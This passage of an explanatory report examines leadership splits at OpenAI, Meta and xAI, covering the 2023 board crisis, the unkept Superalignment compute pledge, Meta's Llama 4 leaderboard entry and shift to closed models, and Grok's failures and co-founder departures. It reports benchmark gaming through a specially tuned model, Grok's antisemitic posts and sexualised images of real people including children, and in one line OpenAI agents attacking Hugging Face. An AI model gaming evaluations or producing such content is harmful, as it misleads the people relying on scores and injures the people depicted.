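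The review is clearly open to question because Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that returned Altman to his job, and because OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. Even so, some of the findings went against Altman. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement, which accused him of not being candid, accurately gave its reasons. Taylor told reporters that the former directors had acted in good faith. A review meant only to clear Altman would probably have criticized them more.

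The finding about safety is accurate if it means that the directors did not fire Altman over a belief that a particular product was dangerous. No former director's testimony reported from the trial contradicts that. But the directors objected that they could not believe Altman, and they expected this problem to become more dangerous as the models improved. McCauley said the board doubted that it could oversee the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Some of the alleged false statements were about safety reviews.

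Altman has rejected the charge of dishonesty, testifying that he "was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He blamed misunderstandings and criticised how the board had removed him. Under questioning from Molo, he refused to agree that the board had fired him for lying, Piedmont Exedra reported. He too attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, along with miscommunication. WilmerHale's findings support his criticism of the removal, since its lawyers concluded that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

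The events of November 2023 count as a split by the definition used for the other companies. Two founders disagreed with a third about who should run OpenAI and how far that person had to answer to the board. It is harder to identify a failure that triggered the split. ChatGPT had launched a year earlier, and outsiders saw the launch as a triumph, though its success may have made the later conflict more likely. According to book excerpts described by Fortune (2025), it set off a rush for funding that Sutskever could no longer control and that strengthened Altman's position.

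### Why the directors lost

The directors had reason to think the company would survive without Altman. Murati already handled much of the daily work, and OpenAI was famous enough to attract a good successor. They kept the plan secret because they feared Altman would block it, so they could not find out beforehand whether the other executives, the researchers or Microsoft would accept the decision. According to Fortune (2023), they had not consulted the largest investors.

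The directors issued a short public statement and added little to it. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification, and Shear demanded evidence. Some of the directors' evidence came from executives, including Murati, who had spoken in confidence, so revealing it could have exposed their sources. The directors might also have feared a lawsuit. Employees, who had even less information than Murati and Shear, had to decide whether to support a chief executive many of them knew or believe an accusation they couldn't assess.

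The employees had money at stake too. After 2019 most of them had signed contracts that included equity in the new business. Some feared losing the chance to sell shares worth millions of dollars, according to a passage Slashdot quoted, apparently from Hao's book. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his own equity.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to resign credible. Without it, hundreds of people would have had to find new jobs separately, each unsure whether the others would follow. But Microsoft was ready to take all of them, as Altman acknowledged in his message of 29 November, so they could leave and keep working together. If they had, control of the company would have been of little use to the nonprofit's board, because its mission depended on building advanced AI and very few people would have been left to do the research.

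Two of the people the plan relied on also changed sides. Murati had supplied much of the evidence and agreed to serve as interim chief executive, but she testified that she wanted Altman to remain because she was afraid of the company "completely blowing up." Sutskever had told Altman he was fired, but days later he pleaded with the other directors to reconsider.

### The departures of 2024

In his message of 29 November, Altman listed 17 members of the leadership team by first name and said they were clearly ready to run the company without him. By the end of October 2024, four of them (Mira Murati, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Miles Brundage) had announced that they were leaving.

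Sutskever was the first to leave, on 14 May 2024. He wrote on X that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. A month later he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence. His farewell gave no hint of a quarrel, but according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. He had lost his board seat and no longer directed Superalignment, the safety team he had co-led. The November crisis had ended his influence six months before he formally resigned, and it probably caused his exit.

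Leike, the team's other leader, announced his resignation on 15 May and gave his reasons two days later. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reports that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" and that they had reached a "breaking point." He wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products." OpenAI was then threatening to take back equity from former employees who criticised it, so he is unlikely to have spoken for show. His exit is also evidence of the split among OpenAI's senior leaders, because his team had relied on Sutskever for support.

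After Leike left, Schulman, another co-founder, had taken over the company's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. On 5 August he announced that he was joining Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research. He said that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to alignment research and that a lack of support for it was not why he was leaving, although observers could easily take a co-founder's move to Anthropic as a protest. He may have been tactful, but no other statement of his from that time suggests a quarrel.

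Murati resigned on 25 September, saying she wanted time and space for her own exploration, and later founded an AI company. Fortune (2024) suggested that she may have left because of her earlier criticism of Altman or OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. Her 2026 testimony confirms that the criticism was serious, but also that she had wanted him to stay, and she remained for ten months after his return. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, announced his resignation the same day, and Altman said the two decisions were independent. The public record doesn't establish why Murati left when she did.

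Brundage advised the company's leaders on how ready they and the world were for AGI. When he announced his departure on 23 October, he wrote that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. He added that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for AGI. OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on it, testified in 2026 that she left because she saw no other job at OpenAI where she could do the same work. She thought the company would struggle to achieve its mission without that work, Piedmont Exedra reported.

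These five people had different reasons for leaving. Leike described a dispute over direction, Sutskever had lost one, and Brundage wanted to work outside the company. Schulman denied that there was a dispute, and Murati did not mention one. Less senior safety researchers were leaving too. By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had gone, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had "gradually lost trust" in OpenAI's leaders. When more leaders left in 2026, around the time OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the leadership had already lost many of its strongest internal critics.

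### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI had announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, four months before the board crisis. The company warned that AI systems far more intelligent than humans could try to kill or enslave people, and admitted that nobody knew how to control such systems. It promised the team's research "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Compute means computing power, mainly the graphics chips used to train and run AI models.

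OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the team had no claim on a fifth of the chips the company bought later. The promise also had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

On the first reading, by mid-May 2024 the team should have received about 17% of all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. On the second, it should have received about 4%, and on the third, which starts at 1% a year, less than 1%.

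Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never kept the promise. The team got its compute from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed each quarter, and its total never came close to 20%. This rules out the most generous reading of the promise. Under the other two readings, the team was not yet due anything like 20%, so the low total doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI was behind. No one has published how much compute the team received.

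OpenAI's refusals of requests for computing power are stronger evidence. Its researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between budget rounds, but the company's leaders routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. A team member quoted by OODA Loop similarly said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but Kahn's source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

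McGrew relayed the refusals to give Sutskever's team more computing power, but other executives, including Murati, took part in the decisions. Murati also gave Sutskever much of his evidence against Altman, so OpenAI's leaders may not have divided cleanly into a safety camp and a product camp.

It is also unclear how much the November crisis contributed to the compute shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse afterwards, and Leike dated his team's struggle to "the past few months." Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. These accounts could both be true, since the shortage may have started early and worsened when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share.

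Within days of Leike's resignation, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was folding the work into its wider research. Altman and Brockman responded to Leike by promising more safety work, emphasizing tests of models under development rather than theoretical work on controlling future ones. This research strategy is defensible because it is hard to test methods for controlling systems that don't exist yet. But OpenAI closed the Superalignment project in the first year of a four-year commitment.

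In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company, and presented this as what it had said in July 2023. But the original promise was for research on controlling superintelligent systems. The new wording changed the policy by letting OpenAI also count work on making its current chatbot refuse dangerous requests.

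### The exit agreements

Former employees had said little in public about any of this, partly because of the agreements OpenAI had them sign when they left. These barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the ban existed. They could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign or later broke the terms. All of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity, some because they feared losing equity.

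The news site Vox revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit paperwork on 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation. Altman replied on X the next day that he had not known about the provision on equity and was "genuinely embarrassed." He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was already changing the paperwork. On 22 May, Vox published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers over equity and carried Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but they made it harder to believe that others had arranged the terms without him.

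On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing them from the ban on criticism, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. The Superalignment promise had weakened while the company's leaders were divided, but these terms improved for former employees after less than a week of public exposure. The threat to equity was in writing, so former employees could show it to a reporter, and OpenAI gave up very little by withdrawing it.

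## Meta, 2025 and 2026: the Llama 4 launch and the retreat from open models

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes, so the board cannot remove him against his will. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive but could not keep the company together without him. In April 2025 Meta launched its Llama 4 family of AI models, which disappointed many developers who tried them. Over the next seven months Zuckerberg hired a new head of AI, set up a new laboratory and cut hundreds of research jobs. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, then told colleagues that he was leaving.

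Llama 4 was a failed launch rather than a safety incident, since it hurt nobody. It also strained Meta's commitment to open weights, the practice of publishing a model's trained parameters so that other people can run and modify them. Meta had made its name in AI with its open Llama models, but the new laboratory's first model, a year after Llama 4, was closed.

### The leaderboard and the missing model

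Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, over the weekend of 5 April 2025 and previewed a larger one called Behemoth. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison copied onto his blog, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena.

LMArena ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But Meta had tuned the ranked version for conversation, and the version developers could download was different.

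The tuning greatly improved Maverick's ranking. The Decoder found that the model fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. LMArena then tested the ordinary version, which came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Several older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked above it.

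Meta had partly disclosed the customisation by including the word "Experimental" in the entry's name, and LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). LMArena still thought Meta should have been clearer. It released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and changed its policy, according to a statement that Willison also reproduced. A few weeks later, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version to rank near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). He offered this as a reason to distrust leaderboards, but Meta had used the score to advertise the model.

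Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* describes a more serious allegation, which remains unproven. An anonymous poster claimed to have resigned from the Llama 4 team because managers had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the last stage of training. Researchers use these test sets to grade finished models, so training on them can inflate the scores. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, replied that the claim was "simply not true," according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

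The research group Epoch AI provides a fairer measure of the model, an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives it a score of 132, which placed it 15th of the 101 models tracked when it came out. That is level with DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model Meta had compared it to on reasoning and coding, so the score supports that part of the announcement. But the same page gives Meta's July 2024 model a score of 128, and four points was little progress for more than eight months of work.

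Behemoth was supposed to be the most powerful of the three. An early version beat some leading models on several benchmarks but trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In May 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had put off the release until the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. The delay suggests that the badly labelled leaderboard entry was not Meta's only problem.

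### Who left and who arrived

Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's long-standing research laboratory, FAIR, announced on 1 April 2025, four days before the Llama 4 launch, that she would leave at the end of May. The anonymous post linked her exit to the benchmarks, a claim repeated in Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*. She could have known of problems when she announced her departure, but the post gave only a secondhand account. Al-Dahle's generative AI group, which was separate from FAIR, was responsible for Llama 4. There is little reason to count her departure as an effect of the failed launch.

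*A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg started asking for outside advice shortly after the failed launch of Llama 4. One of the people he called that April was Alexandr Wang, the young chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied training data to Meta and other AI companies. They spoke for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. He recommended a small team of exceptional researchers and a willingness to start again from nothing.

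In late May Meta split the generative AI group into a product team and a team for the underlying models, and Al-Dahle became co-head of the models team. In June Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Wang joined Meta, reporting directly to Zuckerberg, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s 29-Year-Old AI Chief Says Mark Zuckerberg Has an Unexpected*. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new unit that took in the existing AI groups, with Wang as chief AI officer. A month later he made Shengjia Zhao, a recruit from OpenAI, the unit's chief scientist. LeCun kept his title but now reported to Wang.

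Meta cut about 600 jobs from the unit in October 2025 but spared the small team of new recruits building its next model. FAIR was among the groups that lost people, and Ferra.ru's *ИИ-модели Meta откажутся от открытого исходного кода* (2025) puts its losses in the hundreds. *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) relays a *Financial Times* report of 11 November that LeCun planned to leave within months to start a company.

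Zuckerberg has connected the new structure to the launch. In a podcast interview summarised in UDN's *Meta執行長祖克柏坦承先前錯誤 轉攻AI代理*, he said that Llama 4 had gone off course, that he had believed Meta was on track until after the release, and that he concluded he had set up the whole team wrongly. This is fairly good evidence that the launch led to the restructuring, because a chief executive gains little by admitting that he misjudged his own company's position. The evidence would be stronger if he had said this in 2025, before the new team had any results to show.

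### Two explanations of the failure

As he left Meta, LeCun told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. LeCun said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

LeCun's remark about different models is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because choosing the most flattering version for each benchmark is misleading but isn't the same as training on the answers. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he had lost influence at Meta and was about to compete with it for money and researchers. But on the leaderboard, Meta's own announcement supports him.

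He also blamed Zuckerberg for pressing the group to move too fast, Windows Central reports. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave a different explanation in an interview, *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026). A laboratory normally has some people improving the current model while others try entirely new approaches. According to Bosworth, Meta had put all of its future ideas into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline." When Meta came to build Llama 4, it was behind on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, and on mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model is active for each piece of text.

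The two accounts fit together reasonably well, since a group under pressure to ship is likely to divert its long-term research effort to the next release. Both also place much of the responsibility above the people who built Llama 4. Bosworth said the company had not been focused enough, and Zuckerberg took the blame for the structure. Yet the generative AI group lost its standing, while Bosworth and Zuckerberg kept their jobs.

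That looks only partly like scapegoating. The group had built a disappointing model and, as far as the public record shows, had some part in the misleading entry. Zuckerberg also tried to fix what he thought had caused the failure by rebuilding the team and buying more computing power, when a company looking only for someone to blame could have stopped at a few dismissals.

### Why LeCun left

LeCun disagreed with the direction of Meta's research before Llama 4. He had argued for years that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, would not lead to human-level intelligence. In a paper of June 2022, he proposed systems that learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to plan. He calls these systems world models, and he set up his new company to pursue them. Zuckerberg showed some interest in the idea but put most of Meta's money into language models.

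A successful Llama 4 would not have settled this dispute and might have made it worse, since Meta would have had even more reason to continue with language models. LeCun had lived with the disagreement while he had his own laboratory and considerable freedom, but the reorganisation took some of that away. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*, Landymore interprets the interview to mean that LeCun mostly blamed his departure on his worsening relations with Zuckerberg and Wang. LeCun called Wang young and inexperienced, and said of being managed by him, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do."

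The failed launch probably hastened his departure by leaving him with a new boss and a smaller laboratory, but it did not cause the disagreement. He might well have left Meta eventually even if Llama 4 had topped every ranking honestly.

Whether LeCun's exit was a leadership split depends on how much Meta still needed him. He disagreed with Zuckerberg about what the company should do and left, which meets most of the definition. But Zuckerberg had been able to overrule him on language models for years without losing anyone the company could not replace. By 2025 LeCun was more an eminent critic inside Meta than a member of the group whose support its main decisions required.

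### How open Meta's models are now

In July 2024, Zuckerberg committed Meta to open source AI in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which accompanied the release of Llama 3.1. He expected the model to be an "inflection point" after which most developers would mainly use open source. He also argued that giving models away cost Meta little because it did not make its money by selling access to them.

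The letter did not promise that Meta would open every future model. Three months earlier, Zuckerberg had told Patel that he had not committed to doing so and might hold a model back if its abilities made a release irresponsible. Still, Meta was publishing its largest and best model at the time, so developers could reasonably expect it to continue.

His next letter on the subject, *Personal Superintelligence*, came out on 30 July 2025, a month after he created the new unit, and was more guarded. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. That month *The New York Times* reported that Wang and other leaders of the unit had discussed dropping Behemoth and building a closed model. Meta said its position on open source had not changed.

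Nine months later, Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model. Fortune (2026) noted in April that Meta gave outside developers access only through a private preview for selected partners, which made Muse Spark even more restricted than rivals' paid models. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), but he gave outsiders no details they could verify.

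In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a laptop, and Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Fortune (2026)). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had also promised to open the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within "the next few weeks." Meta did so on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later, under the name Muse Spark Open. This release is based on version 1.2 but has extra safety training, because Meta's own services cannot control what people do with a downloaded copy (Arab48, *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026)). Three days earlier, Meta had announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights closed.

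| Date | Model | Can outsiders download it? | Was it Meta's strongest at release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Yes | Yes |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | Yes, apart from the unfinished Behemoth |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | No | Yes |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Yes | No |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | No | Yes |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Yes | No |

In 2024, Meta released the weights of its best finished model. It now keeps its best model closed and releases the weights of models a step behind. Meta withheld the weights of its main new model for about six months but has since returned to open releases, so the change since 2024 is best described as a partial retreat. Meta says Muse Spark Open is the most capable open-weight model from an American company, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition*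 (2026). If so, developers who want a strong model to modify are still reasonably well served.

Meta's licensing has become more generous in at least one case. Llama's licence required the very largest companies to ask Meta's permission, while Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version* reports that Muse Glimmer has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. But Zuckerberg's commercial argument from 2024 is weaker now that Meta sells outside developers access to Muse Wonder.

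It is unclear how much the Llama 4 launch contributed to Meta's retreat from open models. The launch led Meta to bring in Wang, whose team reportedly discussed a closed model within weeks of starting. But Meta was also spending far more on AI by then, and Chinese companies could learn from anything it published. Those pressures might have led the old team to the same decision.

### How a controlling shareholder changes a team

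Zuckerberg could do all of this because of Meta's share structure. The public buys class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the class B shares, which carry ten. He therefore owns about 14% of the company but has about 62% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary shareholder vote. Shareholders elect the directors and the directors appoint the chief executive, so he in effect decides who can dismiss him.

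Zuckerberg's votes meant that nobody could remove him after Llama 4. His position was also safer than that of OpenAI's directors because Meta could push aside the people who had built its models and still pay its bills with advertising income from Facebook and Instagram. It also had the money to hire a new research group. Meta offered some recruits nine-figure sums, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*.

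Other executives could warn Zuckerberg or the people he had chosen. Witman reports that, according to Wang, chief financial officer Susan Li told Wang repeatedly at the end of 2025 that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms." Meta went ahead anyway, and it expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Investors who dislike this can sell their shares, which may lower the price, but they cannot outvote Zuckerberg.

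The new leaders had their own disagreements. In March 2026 NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive* relayed reports that Wang had lost direct control of some engineering teams. He reportedly wanted to focus on catching up with OpenAI and Google, while Bosworth and Chris Cox, another long-serving executive, wanted products built on Facebook and Instagram data. He also reportedly found Zuckerberg's control suffocating. If the unnamed sources are right, this was a real dispute over direction, but Wang, Bosworth and Cox all stayed and none opposed the others in public. In October Wang was still chief AI officer and was promoting Muse Wonder alongside Zuckerberg.

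Replacing the team was expensive and slow. Muse Spark arrived a year after Llama 4. Its benchmark scores were solid, but it did not match the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic. In May 2026, Meta laid off about a tenth of its workforce and moved some 7,000 people into AI teams. Zuckerberg told staff in July that the reorganisation had not gone as cleanly as it could have and that its bets had not yet succeeded.

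Voting power also cannot prevent researchers from leaving. Andrew Tulloch, a prominent recruit who had co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, decided to leave Meta less than a year after joining. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the news on 9 September, the day after the Muse assistant came out. Tulloch had waited to leave until the launch succeeded.

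## xAI, 2025 and 2026: Grok's harmful outputs and the loss of its co-founders

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven other people, all of whom had left by the end of March 2026. In the previous year the company's chatbot, Grok, had spread claims of a "white genocide", praised Hitler and produced sexualised images of real people, including children. Two of the co-founders left before these failures, and most of the other departures have better-supported explanations, although some press accounts connected the departures with the failures.

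In March 2025 xAI bought Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter. On 2 February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI. Grok replies to people on X through its own account and also has a separate app. The distinction matters because some regulators have authority over X but not over xAI.

### Two failures that xAI blamed on its instructions

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok started telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's message. The change told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, according to the company statement carried by IT-Online. xAI also said someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue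 Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. The company had given much the same explanation for an incident that February, The Decoder (2025) noted.

xAI reversed the change and promised to publish Grok's prompts and tighten its reviews. It did not say what happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a junior employee or one of the company's leaders had made the change.

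The second failure came less than two months later, on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler on X, repeated antisemitic claims and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and limited the account to image replies, according to PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025). Turkey restricted access to Grok the same week because the chatbot had insulted the country's president.

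xAI apologised on 12 July. It traced the problem to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. The update had slipped an outdated instruction into the prompt, which led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*). xAI said that the underlying language model was not at fault.

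Musk disagreed with the company about the cause. In a post quoted by Maginative, he wrote on the day of the apology that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level." The two accounts could both be partly right if an old instruction set off the posts and the model's training made it likely to comply. But if Musk was right, correcting the prompt did not fix the problem in the underlying model.

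Grok 4, released that week, soon had related problems. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the joke about MechaHitler. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) reproduced the company's explanation and found the line xAI had added to the prompt instructing Grok to rely on its own analysis.

### The images of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them or put them in a sexual pose. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) counts at least 23,000 images of children.

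This time the company blamed users instead of a rogue edit. At the start of January, X's safety account warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Musk complained that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship," according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. Blaming users doesn't explain why Grok made the pictures they asked for. Vergnolle argues that the safeguards "were removed, or never built" for speed, edginess and market value. Her article is an opinion piece and doesn't identify who made those decisions, but Grok produced the same kind of picture for weeks, which is hard to describe as a momentary malfunction.

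Regulators responded far more forcefully than they had to the text posts. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it four days to explain itself (RTTNews). Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission was investigating whether X had done so when it built Grok's functions into the network (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

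Neither investigation had produced a decision by late 2026. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties over illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The investigation does not cover xAI, which made the model, because of the scope of British law (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law*). The European case was still undecided in early December. The European Union's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 came before the Grok investigation.

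SpaceX warned prospective investors that investigations into Grok's sexually abusive images might shut it out of some markets, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reported that by December 2025 the company had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about the images.

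### Eleven departures

Most of the dates and roles below come from Fortune (2026), Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026) and The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). The late-February date for Toby Pohlen's departure comes from Vucense, a weaker source.

| Co-founder and role | Left | Next step or reason given |
|---|---|---|
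| Kyle Kosic, infrastructure | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy, research | February 2025 | Later joined the start-up Morph |
| Igor Babuschkin, chief engineer | August 2025 | Started an investment fund for AI safety |
| Greg Yang, research | January 2026 | Lyme disease; stayed as an informal adviser |
| Tony Wu, reasoning team | 9 February 2026 | "It's time for my next chapter" |
| Jimmy Ba, research and safety | 10 February 2026 | Wanted to rethink "the big picture" |
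| Toby Pohlen | Late February 2026 | – |
| Zihang Dai | March 2026 | Co-founded Epochal |
| Guodong Zhang, image generation | 12 March 2026 | Co-founded Epochal |
| Manuel Kroiss, pretraining | Late March 2026 | Co-founded Epochal |
| Ross Nordeen, operations | 27 March 2026 | – |

Nordeen's exit left Musk as the only founder still at xAI. On 24 November 2026, Zhang, Dai and Kroiss launched Epochal, which trains AI to forecast events by replaying archived web pages. According to *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million* (Faisal, 2026), Zhang put in $100 million of his own money. Babuschkin has also started an AI company, River AI, with other former employees of xAI and Tesla (RBC-Ukraine, citing Bloomberg).

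Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, announced her resignation in the week of Grok's Hitler posts of 8 July, but she had reportedly been planning to leave for months, so the posts cannot have prompted her decision. Her announcement did not mention Grok, and she ran the social network and did not direct the model's development. She is sometimes added to this list because of the timing.

### Did the failures drive them out?

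Kosic and Szegedy had both left before May 2025, so none of the three failures can explain their exits. The failures more plausibly explain Babuschkin's. He left about a month after the antisemitic posts and went on to start a fund that supports AI safety, so he may well have thought xAI was doing too little about safety. But that is a guess based on his later work, and successful engineers often start funds for other reasons.

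The other eight co-founders left in under three months. xAI had lost only three in the nearly three years before that, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the increase. The scandal over the images is one possible explanation, since two of the eight had jobs close to it. Ba led safety work, and Zhang oversaw image generation.

Neither man appears to have given the images as his reason. In his farewell, quoted in The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026), Ba predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves could arrive within a year, and said that he wanted "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture." Those remarks could reflect worries about safety, but he also praised the team and promised to remain its friend. The Next Web reported that he had resigned amid tensions over demands to improve the performance of xAI's models. If that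 was why he left, the dispute was about the company's direction and was not caused by the harm to the people in the images.

Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* grouped the departures of Wu and Ba with those of researchers who had resigned from other laboratories with public warnings, but it cited no such warning from Wu or Ba. By contrast, The Decoder's *Second xAI co-founder Tony Wu departs as Musk folds money-losing AI venture* concluded from Wu's warm thanks to Musk that his exit was probably unrelated to the controversies. This isn't strong evidence either, because a founder who leaves just before a stock listing has good reasons to be polite even if he objects to the chatbot's outputs.

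More evidence links the departures to the merger and the reorganisation that followed it. Wu and Ba left a week after SpaceX bought xAI. Musk then wrote that he had restructured the company to make it faster, and that this "unfortunately required parting ways with some people," as quoted in Dagens' *Half of xAI’s cofounders are gone*. He didn't name them. Musk may have pushed some of the co-founders out, so The Next Web's conclusion that every one of them had chosen to leave is too confident.

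Musk's later remarks suggest that he was unhappy with how xAI had been built and with its coding tools. On 12 March, the day Zhang announced his exit, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up" (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026)). The Next Web reports that he also admitted xAI's coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Like Zuckerberg after Llama 4, Musk found his models behind the competition and replaced much of the team.

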